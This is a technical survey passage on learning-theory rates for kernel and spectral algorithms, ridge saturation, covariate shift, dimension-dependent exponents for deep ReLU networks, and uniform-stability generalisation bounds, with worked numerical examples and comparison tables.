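In *On the Optimality of Misspecified Spectral Algorithms*, Zhang, Li and Lin (2023) removed the assumption that the target is bounded. A target with β < α may be unbounded, but they show that its q-th moment is finite for q = 2α/(α − β), where α can be any number above the smallest possible index. Such a target is therefore very large only on a set of small probability. They truncate it there and show that the inputs in that set have too little effect to change the rate. The lower bound can then use all targets that satisfy the source condition, and the upper and lower bounds have the same rate for every β between α − p and 2.

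If α can be arbitrarily close to p, this covers the whole range 0 < β ≤ 2. Besides Sobolev kernels and kernels with bounded eigenfunctions, Zhang and colleagues show that α can be this close to p, when inputs are uniform, for periodic kernels that depend only on x − x′ and for kernels on the sphere that depend only on the angle between inputs and have polynomially decaying eigenvalues. *On the Optimality of Misspecified Kernel Ridge Regression* proves in the same way that ridge regression is optimal for Sobolev kernels. The Sobolev problem is no easier for bounded targets, because one can also build hard targets from many small, separate bumps, which are bounded for every s > 0.

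Zhang and colleagues also tested the result on unbounded targets with a source exponent of 0.4, using two kernels with p = 1/2. For sample sizes from 1,000 to 5,000, the fitted exponents were close to the predicted 0.4/0.9 = 4/9. They report the curves for the best of several constants in λ, so the experiment tests only the exponent.

For β ≤ α − p, Zhang and colleagues obtain only the slower exponent β/α. *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* says that its authors know of no RKHS whose smallest index exceeds p, in which case this range would be empty. However, it is easy to construct an artificial one. Let the inputs be the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, where 1/i has probability proportional to i^(−3/2). Let the i-th eigenfunction be non-zero only at 1/i, with eigenvalue i^(−2). The kernel is continuous and p = 1/2, but the sum in the embedding property is of order i^(3/2−2α)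 at the point 1/i, so α must be at least 3/4.

The slower exponent is the right one in this example. Suppose β = 0.1. For i = n^(2/3), the point 1/i has probability below 1/n, so most samples miss it. The source condition allows a target that is nonzero only at this point and has a squared L2 norm of order i^(−0.2) = n^(−0.133). The target's sign cannot be determined from a sample that misses the point, so no algorithm can guarantee a better exponent than β/α = 0.133. The formula β/(β + p) would give 0.167.

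Wang proves that the range β + p > α also suffices for random features, a cheaper approximation to kernel ridge regression.

### Saturation

For β > 2, the lower bound still has the exponent β/(β + p), and the upper bound for ridge regression stays at 2/(2 + p). Researchers had suspected for decades that the algorithm was responsible for the gap. Li and colleagues proved it. Suppose that the eigenvalues decay exactly like i^(−1/p), that the kernel is Hölder continuous and that the noise variance is bounded away from zero. Then for every fixed non-zero target with β ≥ 2, and however λ tends to zero with n, the excess risk averaged over the noise is at least

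c n^(−2/(2+p))

with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs, for large n. Unlike the minimax lower bound, this applies to each target separately, even the easiest ones.

The proof fixes the inputs and splits the error into squared bias and variance. The squared bias is λ²‖(Lₙ + λ)⁻¹f*‖₂², which is at least a constant times λ². The variance is at least of order λ^(−p)/n, so no λ makes both of smaller order than n^(−2/(2+p)). Most of the work is in replacing Lₙ by L. For an upper bound, the error from this replacement can be as large as the main term, but here it must be of smaller order. The 2024 revision corrects two lemmas in the published proof and leaves the theorem unchanged.

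Li and colleagues illustrate the result with the kernel min(x, x′), the second eigenfunction √2 sin(3πx/2) as the target, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. This target satisfies the source condition for every β. They compare ridge regression with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, stopped at time 1/λ. For several assumed values b of the source exponent, they set λ proportional to n^(−1/(b+p)) and fit an exponent to the average error over 100 trials.

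| Assumed b | Ridge, measured | Ridge, predicted | Gradient flow, measured | Gradient flow, predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 3.0 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 3.5 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The ridge exponent peaks at b = 2, while the gradient-flow exponent keeps rising. For larger b, the measured ridge exponents are somewhat higher than predicted but fall in the same way.

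### Filters that do not saturate

Ridge regression, gradient flow and spectral cut-off are spectral algorithms, which means they have the form f̂ = φ(Lₙ)hₙ, where φ is a filter and φ(Lₙ) replaces the unstable inverse of Lₙ. They differ in the factor φ(μ) by which they multiply the coefficient of hₙ on an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ.

| | Ridge regression | Gradient flow | Spectral cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
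| Filter φ(μ) | 1/(μ + λ) | (1 − e^(−μ/λ))/μ | 1/μ if μ ≥ λ, otherwise 0 |
| Fraction of the coefficient lost | λ/(μ + λ) | e^(−μ/λ) | 0 if μ ≥ λ, otherwise 1 |
| Fraction lost at μ = 0.1, λ = 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.000045 | 0 |

The fraction lost under ridge regression limited the earlier bias bound to β = 2. For gradient flow, the fraction lost at a fixed μ falls faster than any power of λ as λ shrinks. The qualification of a filter is the largest power v for which the lost fraction is at most a constant times (λ/μ)^v. It is 1 for ridge regression and unlimited for the other two. The squared bias falls like λ^β for β up to twice the qualification. Zhang and colleagues prove their optimality result for all spectral algorithms up to this limit. Lin and Reimherr mention that later work extended the saturation theorem to spectral algorithms.

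The difference can be sizeable at ordinary sample sizes. In Li and colleagues' example with n = 10,000, if Lₙ is replaced by L, ridge regression has an average error of about 0.00009 at its best λ (0.00019), while gradient flow has about 0.000017 at its best stopping time. To avoid shrinking the one coefficient that matters, ridge regression needs a λ so small that it fits as much noise as about 18 free parameters would, compared with about four for gradient flow.

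Fitting a second ridge regression to the residuals of the first and adding the two fits raises the limit from β = 2 to β = 4, because it squares the fraction lost.

### When test inputs follow a different distribution

All these rates assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Under covariate shift, the two input distributions differ but the distribution of y given x is the same. For example, two hospitals may see patients of different ages but use the same diagnostic criteria. The regression function f* does not change, but the excess risk is now the squared difference between the estimator and f*, averaged over the test inputs.

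Let w(x) be the density of the test inputs divided by that of the training inputs. If w never exceeds W, the excess risk on the test distribution is at most W times the excess risk on the training distribution, so the learning rate of an ordinary fit keeps the same exponent on the test distribution. For example, W = 2 if the test inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the training density is 0.5 on the left half and 1.5 on the right.

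When w is unbounded, this argument fails. The usual remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's loss by w(xᵢ). The average of w(x)g(x) over training inputs equals the average of g(x) over test inputs, so the weighted version of Lₙ concentrates around the integral operator of the test distribution. However, a rare training input with a large weight can dominate the fit.

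Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, analyse weighted spectral algorithms, including for targets outside the RKHS, which earlier work on this problem had excluded. Their main condition limits the moments of w. It holds, for instance, if the test probability that w exceeds t falls at least as fast as exp(−tᵘ/c) for constants u ≥ 1 and c > 0, and bounded weights correspond to u = ∞. For β > α, they choose

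λ = n^(−1/(β+p+(α−p)/u)),

apart from an arbitrarily small change in α. With bounded weights, this is the usual λ, and the rate is minimax optimal. Heavier tails require a larger λ, unless α is close to p. With β = 1, p = 1/4, α = 1/2 and u = 1, the bias bound λ^β has the exponent 0.67, compared with 0.80 for bounded weights.

The moment condition excludes some simple cases. If test inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the training density is 2x, the weight is 1/(2x), and its average over the test inputs is infinite. For unbounded weights, Liu and Guo also propose truncating w, which introduces some bias but stops single examples from dominating. They show that truncation gives nearly optimal rates when f* is in the RKHS.

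For rougher targets, they still have to assume that f* is bounded. Zhang and colleagues' truncation argument does not carry over, because a target with finite moments under the test distribution can have infinite moments under the training distribution.

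## How smoothness and input dimension set the exponent

The exponent 2s/(2s+d) appears for Sobolev balls, Gaussian kernels of shrinking width and ridge regression. A much simpler method also attains it, and the calculation takes a few lines.

### Cutting the cube into cells

Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit cube in d dimensions. We cut the cube into h^(−d) cells of side h and predict the average training output in each cell. This extends the earlier example with k bins to d dimensions.

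Suppose first that f* has Hölder smoothness s ≤ 1, meaning that |f*(x) − f*(x′)| is at most a constant times the distance between x and x′ to the power s. Within a cell, f* then varies by at most a constant times h^s, so the squared bias is of order h^(2s). A cell holds about nh^d examples, so the variance of its average is about σ²/(nh^d). Leaving out constants, the excess risk is

h^(2s) + 1/(nh^d).

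The two terms are equal when h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), and the excess risk is then of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

For s > 1, a local average is too crude. A smooth function usually has a slope, so a constant misses it by order h within the cell, however many derivatives the function has. Fitting a polynomial by least squares in each cell fixes this, with degree m equal to the largest whole number below s. For s > 1, Hölder smoothness s means that the derivatives up to order m are bounded and those of order m satisfy the earlier inequality with the power s − m. By Taylor's theorem, some polynomial of degree m is then within a constant times h^s of f* on the cell. The variance is proportional to the number of coefficients per cell, which depends on d and m but not on n, so the exponent stays the same.

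For s = 2 and d = 4, each cell needs a linear function with five coefficients. With n = 100 million, the best h is about 0.1, which gives 10,000 cells with 10,000 examples each and an error of order 0.0001.

With N = h^(−d) cells, the squared bias is N^(−2s/d) and the variance is N/n, so for a given N the dimension affects only the bias. Girosi derives the same N^(−2s/d) for trigonometric polynomials with N coefficients and quotes a theorem that no other fixed set of N basis functions has a better exponent over the whole smoothness class.

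### The same exponent from a kernel

For a Sobolev kernel of order t, we have β = s/t and p = d/(2t). The exponent for ridge regression is therefore

β/(β + p) = (s/t)/(s/t + d/(2t)) = 2s/(2s + d),

and t cancels. The other quantities match as well. The best λ is n^(−2t/(2s+d)), which puts the frequency cut-off λ^(−1/(2t)) at n^(1/(2s+d)), or 1/h. The effective dimension is of order λ^(−p) = n^(d/(2s+d)), the number of cells. The cell calculation gives an average error, whereas Fischer and Steinwart's kernel bound holds with high probability.

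### Stone's lower bound

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method has a better exponent over the whole class of functions with smoothness s. The earlier lower-bound argument for kernels also works here if we replace the eigenfunctions with bumps of height h^s, one in each cell, each pointing up or down. At h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), a cell contains too few data points to determine the direction of its bump reliably, and each wrong guess gives a squared error of order h^(2s) on that cell.

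The amount of data needed to halve the squared error is 2^(1+d/(2s)) times the original amount.

| d | Exponent, s = 2 | Data needed to halve the error, s = 2 | Data needed to halve the error, s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.29 | 11 times | 64 times |
| 100 | 0.038 | 67 million times | 2 × 10¹⁵ times |

This is the curse of dimensionality. Smoothness can offset it, but only if s grows in proportion to d. An exponent of 1/2 requires s = d/2, which for 100 inputs means 50 derivatives, and we rarely know that a real regression function is that smooth. Stone's theorem covers every algorithm, so a faster rate needs an assumption other than smoothness.

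### Inputs near a low-dimensional set

Photographs taken from a circle around an object may have thousands of pixels each, but they form a one-dimensional curve in pixel space. If the inputs lie on an m-dimensional surface, only about h^(−m) cells of width h contain any data, and each of these holds about nh^m examples. The bias is unchanged, so balancing it against the variance gives the rate n^(−2s/(2s+m)).

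*Construction of neural networks for realization of localized deep learning* (Chui, Lin and Zhou, 2018) proves this rate, on average over samples, for an unknown smooth manifold. The paper builds a network with three hidden layers directly from the data. The first layer maps each patch of the manifold to m coordinates, and the other two find the cell containing the input and average the outputs in that cell. Because the fit is constant on each cell, this construction benefits from smoothness only up to s = 1.

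Real inputs rarely lie exactly on a surface. Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, therefore assume only a bound on the number of cells that cover the inputs at scale h. If noise moves the inputs up to a distance r off the surface, this number is still of order h^(−m) as long as h is above about 3r. With m = 2, s = 2 and r = 0.01, the best h stays above that limit until n is about a billion (ignoring constants). For larger n, the noisy inputs fill cells in every direction, and the full input dimension sets the exponent again.

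Not knowing the surface increases the error bound by only a logarithmic factor. Nagler and Langer show that if a function class is to work for every m-dimensional set rather than one known set, the logarithm of its covering number must be larger by a factor of log(1/ε). Their rate for networks is n^(−2s/(2s+m)) (log n)^(2s/(2s+m)). Hamm and Steinwart's result for kernels, which uses the box-counting dimension, has the same exponent of n.

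### Additive models and compositions

In an additive model, f* is a sum of d functions of one variable each. Estimating f* therefore reduces to d one-dimensional problems, so the exponent is 2s/(2s+1) and d affects only the constant. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) credits Horowitz and Mammen with the same exponent for generalised additive models, in which an unknown function of one variable transforms the sum.

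Compositions are a broader class. Suppose that f* is a chain of simpler functions, each of which takes only a few outputs of the previous stage as its inputs. Bauer and Kohler proved rates of this kind for functions that alternate sums and compositions. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, treats general compositions. Let the functions at stage i have smoothness sᵢ and depend on at most kᵢ variables. The rate is the slowest of

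n^(−2sᵢ*/(2sᵢ*+kᵢ)), where sᵢ* = sᵢ × Π min(sⱼ, 1) over all later stages j.

The product is there because a rough later stage can magnify errors. If the last stage is a square root, an error of 0.01 in its input can become an error of 0.1 in its output, so a smoothness of 2 at the previous stage counts only as 1. If every stage has smoothness of at least 1, this loss does not occur. A function of 100 variables built from functions of two variables, each with s = 2, therefore has exponent 2/3.

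Schmidt-Hieber proves that sparse networks attain this rate up to a factor log³ n, and that no method can improve the exponent when each stage depends on at most as many variables as every earlier stage provides. For f*(x) = g(x₁ + … + x_d), with g of smoothness s, networks attain the exponent 2s/(2s+1), but estimators that expand f* in a fixed wavelet basis can't do better than 2s/(2s+d), because the basis has no functions aligned with the direction x₁ + … + x_d.

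Nagler and Langer combine the two ideas in a model where each stage can depend on few variables or receive inputs from a low-dimensional set. The stage with the largest ratio of dimension to smoothness determines the rate. They assume smoothness of at least 1 throughout, so an error grows by at most a constant factor C per stage. With C = 2, ten stages can multiply an error by up to about 1,000, and this constant does not appear in the exponent.

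### Barron's class

Andrew Barron's condition requires the integral of ‖ω‖ |F(ω)| over all frequencies ω to be finite, where F is the Fourier transform of the target. Barron showed in 1991 that a network with one hidden layer of N units can then approximate the target with a squared error of at most c/N, so the exponent of N does not depend on the input dimension d. The bound holds because such a function is a weighted average of waves. If we draw N waves at random in proportion to their weights, their average has a variance of order 1/N, whatever the dimension.

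Each unit has d + 2 parameters, so the sample error is of order Nd/n up to logarithms. Choosing N = √(n/d) balances this against the approximation error of order 1/N and gives an excess risk of order √(d/n). Liu (2025), in *Error bounds for learning in reproducing kernel Banach spaces*, quotes a bound for two-layer networks that depends less on dimension, with a sample term of log n × √((log d)/n). Liu's own bound covers a more general family of possibly infinitely wide networks. It is n^(−1/max(2,p)) up to a logarithm, where p is the number of parameters of one unit, so it again suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

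Girosi calls the dimension-free rate a "trick" because the class becomes more restrictive as d grows. Having s derivatives in the Sobolev sense guarantees Barron's condition only when s > d/2 + 1, and the exponent 2s/(2s+d) then already exceeds 1/2. The dimension-free rate is an improvement for rougher functions that still satisfy the condition, such as functions of a single projection of x.

For a problem with d = 100 and s = 2, the assumptions compare as follows, with logarithms left out.

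| Assumption | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothness only | 2s/(2s+d) | 67 million times |
| Inputs on a surface of dimension m = 4 | 2s/(2s+m) | 4 times |
| Additive | 2s/(2s+1) | 2.4 times |
| Composition of functions of k = 2 variables | 2s/(2s+k) | 2.8 times |
| Barron's class | 1/2 | 4 times |

### Deep networks: size in place of a penalty

A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the function max(u, 0), applied to each coordinate. With W units per layer (its width) and L layers (its depth), it has about W²L weights. The estimator is the network that minimises the empirical risk among all networks of a given width and depth with bounded weights. The size of the network takes the place of λ.

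*Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) obtains the exact rate from two bounds. We write S for W²L² log W.

- For every f* in a Hölder ball of smoothness s, some network of this size is within CS^(−s/d) of f* at every input.
- The logarithm of the covering number of the network class, at the relevant radius, is of order S.

An inequality due to Ou and Bölcskei bounds the average excess risk by a constant times the squared approximation error plus the logarithm of the covering number divided by n. Together these give

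S^(−2s/d) + S/n,

which is the balance for the cells with S in place of N. The best S is n^(d/(2s+d)), and the rate is n^(−2s/(2s+d)) without any logarithm.

The resemblance arises because the approximating network computes local polynomials. One part finds the cell that contains x, another retrieves the Taylor coefficients for that cell, and a third multiplies them by powers of the distance to the cell's corner. A final step smooths over the cell boundaries. It is not obvious how the network stores the coefficients, because it handles about S cells with only W²L weights, fewer by a factor of L log W. With W = 20 and L = 3, S is about 10,800 and the number of weights is about 1,200.

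The network manages this by storing many coefficients as successive digits of one number, which later layers read off a few at a time. Earlier constructions stored each coefficient separately. With K cells per axis, each coefficient needs an accuracy of about K^(−s). This takes a number of digits proportional to log K, which introduced an extra logarithm. Nagler's improvement uses the smoothness of f* a second time. For example, when s = 2 and K = 100, values of f* at neighbouring grid points differ by up to about 0.01, but their second differences (the changes in those differences) are only about 0.0001. This is the required accuracy, so one digit per grid point is enough to store the second difference, and the network recovers the values by repeated addition. In several dimensions, the construction joins the rows of the grid with smooth bridges, because a jump from the end of one row to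 the start of the next would produce a large difference.

Logarithmic factors can dominate a bound at realistic sample sizes. Nagler and Langer note that for s = 1 and d = 10, a bound of n^(−1/6)(log n)⁴ increases with n until n exceeds 10¹⁰. The size of the weights also matters. If the weights are unbounded, the covering number in the largest-difference distance is infinite, and if they grow exponentially with depth, the covering bound is too large to give the optimal rate.

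Limiting the size of the networks also avoids a problem with least squares over very large classes. The Hölder ball has covering exponent q = d/s, so for s < d/2 its entropy integral diverges and the general bound for least squares over the whole ball is only n^(−s/d). For s = 2 and d = 10, that is n^(−0.20) instead of n^(−0.29). The covering number of a network class of fixed size grows only like a power of 1/η as the radius η shrinks, so its entropy integral converges. The approximation error accounts for the functions in the ball that lie outside the network class.

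None of this removes the curse of dimensionality. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* likewise notes that least-squares networks match Stone's rate for smooth targets and need further structure to do better.

### Averages and high probability

The theorems of Nagler, of Nagler and Langer, and of Schmidt-Hieber all assume Gaussian noise and bound the excess risk averaged over samples. Such a bound can be small even when the excess risk is very large on rare samples, as with the one-inclusion graph algorithm.

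For bounded outputs, the ratio argument behind Theorem C* closes the gap. Network classes are not convex, so the comparison has to be with f* itself, as in the proof for regularised least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is then at most

C[S^(−2s/d) + (S + log(1/δ))/n].

For s = 2, d = 4 and n = 100 million, the rate is 0.0001, while the confidence term log(1/δ)/n is only about 0.00000014 at δ = one in a million.

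*Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference* (2018) gives non-asymptotic bounds for a general family of regression losses. Ding, Li and Xue (2025), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, prove high-probability bounds for networks trained with the quantile loss or the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. These bounds hold even if the noise has infinite variance, but for least squares under such noise, Ding, Li and Xue bound only the average error.

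### The exact minimiser and the trained network

All these results concern a network whose empirical risk is at or very near the minimum over the class. Gradient descent on a non-convex problem may stop at a higher empirical risk. Schmidt-Hieber measures this gap by Δ, the average difference between the trained network's empirical risk and the smallest empirical risk in the class.

By the theorem about Δ, the trained network has the statistical rate (with its logarithms) if Δ is below that rate. If Δ is above it, the excess risk is between Δ/C and CΔ for some constant C. For example, if the statistical rate is 0.001 and training typically stops 0.01 above the minimum, the excess risk is of order 0.01, and more data helps only if it also reduces Δ. Nagler's theorem similarly allows training to stop n^(−2s/(2s+d)) above the minimum.

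Schmidt-Hieber leaves open the separate problem of how Δ behaves for stochastic gradient descent. A heuristic from the physics of spin glasses suggests that the local minima lie in a band just above the global minimum, and that the size of the band depends on the network's width. A proof of this would bound Δ for any method that reaches a local minimum. The approximation theorems don't help, because they only show that good weights exist. Proofs can use weights that pack digit strings into single numbers, but there is little reason to expect gradient descent to find such weights.

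The limit on network size also matters, because a network large enough to fit every noisy label has S of order n or more, which makes the bound S/n useless even if the network predicts well.

### When the dimension grows with the sample

So far d has been fixed while n grows, but in many applications n is only a modest power of d. With 50,000 examples and 100 inputs, for instance, n is about d^2.35. The cell method is unusable here, since even two cells per axis make 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, cells. Networks have the same difficulty. The constants in Nagler's approximation theorem grow only polynomially with d, but for s = 2 and d = 100, S^(−s/d) does not fall to 1/2 until S reaches 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵.

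Kernel methods do learn something here, which we can describe using the kernel's eigenvalues. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions and the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. The eigenfunctions are then polynomials. About d^k/k! of them have degree k, and these share an eigenvalue. Since the eigenvalues, counted once per eigenfunction, sum to k(x, x), which we can take to be 1, this shared eigenvalue is at most about k!/d^k. For d = 100, there are 100 eigenfunctions of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3.

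Estimating a group takes at least as many examples as it has functions. With 50,000 examples, ridge regression can estimate the linear and quadratic parts of f* but almost none of the cubic part. Ghorbani, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari proved a general version in 2021. If n is well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1), these kernel methods can learn the part of f* of degree up to ℓ, and their excess risk is at least about the squared norm of the rest. If the cubic part of f* has squared norm 0.3, for example, the excess risk stays near 0.3 from roughly 50,000 examples until n approaches 171,600. This holds even if the cubic part depends on a single input, because the kernel treats all directions alike. An additive model would learn such a target from far fewer examples.

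The source condition forces the higher-degree parts to be small. For β = 1, the squared norm of the part above degree ℓ is at most of order d^(−(ℓ+1)), and estimating the degrees up to ℓ adds a variance of order d^ℓ/n. With d = 100, the best choice of ℓ gives an error of about 0.01 at n = 100, ignoring constants. The error is still about 0.01 at n = 10,000, because estimating the linear part adds at least as much error as it removes. At n = 1,000,000 the error falls to about 0.0001.

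## How the bound depends on the confidence level and on the noise

Two bounds with the same exponent of n can depend very differently on δ. One may contain a factor of log(1/δ) and the other a power of 1/δ, which is much larger when δ is small. Which factor we can prove depends on how many moments of the error we can bound, and heavy-tailed noise limits that number.

### From moments to confidence

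Let X ≥ 0 be an error that varies from sample to sample, and let A_m be the m-th root of the average of X^m. Markov's inequality, applied to X^m, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ

X ≤ A_m δ^(−1/m).

For m = 1 this is the earlier conversion of an average bound, with its factor of 1/δ. At δ = one in a million, the factor falls from a million to 1,000 for m = 2 and to 32 for m = 4. If A_m is at most Am for every m ≥ 2, we can choose m to suit δ. Taking m = log(1/δ) makes δ^(−1/m) equal to e, and the bound becomes

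X ≤ eA log(1/δ).

If A_m grows only like √m, the same choice gives √(log(1/δ)).

### Uniform stability

Earlier sections bounded the gap between R(f̂) and Rₙ(f̂) by considering every function that f̂ might be. Algorithmic stability offers another way, which does not involve the size of H. Let f̂ be the function an algorithm learns from a sample, and let f̂′ be the function it learns after we replace one example. The algorithm has uniform stability γ if, for every sample, every replacement and every point (x, y), the losses of f̂ and f̂′ at that point differ by at most γ. (The letter γ stood for the Bernstein exponent earlier.)

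Stability implies that the average risk and the average empirical risk differ by at most γ. Swapping the i-th training example with a fresh one leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the average loss of f̂ at its i-th training example equals the average loss at the fresh example of f̂′, the function trained after the swap. By stability, this is within γ of the average loss of f̂ at the fresh example, which is the average risk. Averaging over i gives the bound.

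Penalised minimisation is stable when the loss is convex in the prediction and has slope at most L. The pinball and logistic losses satisfy both conditions. Suppose that k(x, x) ≤ 1. Let F(f) = Rₙ(f) + λ‖f‖², and let F′ be the same objective after one observation is replaced.

1. The penalty gives F and F′ a minimum curvature, so moving away from a minimiser costs at least λ times the squared distance. Hence F(f̂′) ≥ F(f̂) + λ‖f̂ − f̂′‖² and F′(f̂) ≥ F′(f̂′) + λ‖f̂ − f̂′‖².
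2. Adding these inequalities bounds 2λ‖f̂ − f̂′‖² by [F(f̂′) − F′(f̂′)] − [F(f̂) − F′(f̂)]. F and F′ differ only in one example, which has weight 1/n. The right-hand side is therefore at most 2L/n times the largest difference between f̂ and f̂′, which is at most ‖f̂ − f̂′‖.
3. Dividing gives ‖f̂ − f̂′‖ ≤ L/(λn). The loss at any point changes by at most L times this distance, so

γ ≤ L²/(λn).

With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the stability is 0.01. The slope of the squared loss is unbounded, so the argument applies to it only when the predictions and outputs are bounded.

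### Five bounds on the generalisation gap

Let all losses lie between 0 and 1. Each bound below on |R(f̂) − Rₙ(f̂)| is the sum of a stability term and a sampling term of order √(log(1/δ)/n), which would appear even for a fixed function.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) obtained the original bound from McDiarmid's inequality. Replacing one example changes the risk by at most γ and the empirical risk by at most γ + 1/n, so the gap changes by at most 2γ + 1/n. The inequality then gives a deviation of order γ√(n log(1/δ)), about √n times the bound on the average gap. If γ is of order n^(−1/2), the average gap tends to zero but the high-probability bound does not.

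Feldman and Vondrák (*Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, 2018) reduced the stability term to √(γ log(1/δ)). They also proved that the mean square of the gap is of order γ² + 1/n, which suggested that the right dependence on γ was linear. Feldman and Vondrák (*High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, 2019) then obtained a linear dependence with two logarithmic factors. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (*Sharper bounds for uniformly stable algorithms*, 2020) gave a shorter proof with a smaller confidence factor and asked whether the remaining log n was necessary. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (*Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, August 2026) removed the log n factor.

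The table compares the stability terms for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, without their constants. The sampling term is about 0.021.

| Year | Stability term | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | γ√(n log(1/δ)) | 2.1 | 0.021 |
| 2018 | √(γ log(1/δ)) | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| 2019 | γ log n log(n/δ) | 1.3 | 0.013 |
| 2020 | γ log n log(1/δ) | 0.42 | 0.0042 |
| 2026 | γ log(1/δ) | 0.046 | 0.00046 |

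At γ = 0.01, the 2018 term is smaller than the 2019 and 2020 terms. The 2020 term is smaller than the 2018 term only when γ is below about 0.0026. At γ = 1/n, even the 2002 term is no larger than the sampling term, so the later improvements matter mainly for less stable algorithms.

The constants are large. In a second paper, *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026), the stability term is 84γ log(e²/δ). This term is 5.5 at γ = 0.01, which makes the bound vacuous, and 0.055 at γ = 0.0001. The paper also replaces the sampling term with one that depends on the variance of the loss. Ignoring constants, the main part of the new term is about ten times smaller than the usual one if the learned function has a risk of 0.01.

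### How the last logarithm disappeared

All the recent proofs start from a reduction by Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy. For each i, they replace the i-th example zᵢ with a fresh one and retrain. They define gᵢ as the risk of the retrained function minus its loss at zᵢ, averaged over the fresh example. The retrained function does not depend on zᵢ, so gᵢ has mean zero over zᵢ for any fixed values of the other examples. The average of g₁, …, gₙ differs from the generalisation gap by at most 2γ, and replacing any example other than zᵢ changes gᵢ by at most 2γ.

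Next, we split gᵢ into its mean given zᵢ and a remainder hᵢ. The means are independent and bounded, and they produce the sampling term. The remainder averages to zero over zᵢ with the other examples fixed, and also over the other examples with zᵢ fixed. The sum of the hᵢ is hard to bound because they all depend on the same examples.

Random signs show what size to expect. Let ε₁, …, εₙ be independent signs, and let hᵢ be (γ/2)εᵢ times the sum of the other signs. If T is the sum of all the signs, the hᵢ add up to

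(γ/2)(T² − n).

T² is typically of order n, so this sum is typically of order γn, whereas McDiarmid's inequality would only give a bound of order γn^(3/2). With probability around δ, T² reaches roughly 2n log(1/δ), and the sum reaches γn log(1/δ). Dividing the sum by n gives γ log(1/δ), which is the 2026 stability term.

To prove such a bound for arbitrary hᵢ, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy grouped the examples into blocks of doubling size. There are about log₂ n block sizes, and each adds a term of order γn log(1/δ), which is where the extra logarithm came from. The August proof by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen does not use blocks. It first treats random signs, where hᵢ is εᵢ times a function of the other signs. Bounding an exponential moment of the sum then comes down to bounding the average of a product

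(1 + ε₁a₁)(1 + ε₂a₂)⋯(1 + εₙaₙ),

where each aᵢ is small, does not depend on εᵢ and changes little when one of the other signs flips.

This average equals the expected number of fixed points of a random map. The map uses thresholds u₁, …, uₙ drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], and sends a string of signs x to the string whose i-th sign is + if uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x) and − otherwise. Each string x is a fixed point with probability equal to the product of the factors (1 + xᵢaᵢ(x))/2, and summing these probabilities over all 2ⁿ strings gives the average.

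It remains to show that many fixed points rarely occur together. Suppose x is a fixed point and y differs from it in s places. For y to be a fixed point too, each of the s thresholds must fall between aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(y), which are very close together. This is impossible for s = 1, because aᵢ does not depend on the sign that changed. Summing the probabilities over all y shows that a fixed point has fewer than two others on average, so the expected number of fixed points stays below a constant that does not depend on n. To extend the result from signs to arbitrary data, the proof draws two copies of every example and uses random signs to select one of them. In the final bound on the m-th moment of the sum, the coefficient of mnγ is 16. The 2020 coefficient was 12√2⌈log₂ n⌉, or about 238 for n = 10,000.

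The proof in *Algorithmic Stability I* covers vector-valued quantities such as gradients and allows each example to have a different sensitivity. It uses a single operator to handle all pairs of examples at once, with weights proportional to their squared sensitivities.

### Stability alone gives nothing better

The example with random signs does not settle whether γ log(1/δ) is optimal for learning, because each hᵢ can be as large as γn/2, and bounded losses do not allow this when γ is much larger than 1/n. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) constructs a learner with bounded loss and a gap of order γ + n^(−1/2), but only with constant probability. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, matched the whole curve for bounded losses. For all large n there is one learning problem with absolute loss in which, for every δ between e^(−cn) and 1/e,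 the gap is at least a constant times

min{1, γ log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n)}

with probability at least δ.

*Algorithmic Stability I* proves the same for every n and every δ ≤ 1/e, with the constant 1/256 and a somewhat simpler construction. Each input has exponentially many binary features, each equal to 1 with probability one half. The algorithm counts how many training inputs have each feature. If a count exceeds about 3n/4 by r, the algorithm lowers the loss by γr/2, up to a cap, at every input with that feature. At least three quarters of the training inputs have the feature, but only half of new inputs do, so the gap is at least γr/8. Replacing one example changes each count by at most one, which keeps the algorithm stable. There are so many features that the probability of some count exceeding the threshold by r falls only exponentially in r, so r is of order log(1/δ) with probability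 δ.

Nobody would use such a learner. Dewasurendra points out that a better bound for a particular optimiser must use some property besides its stability and the range of the loss, such as the curvature of the objective.

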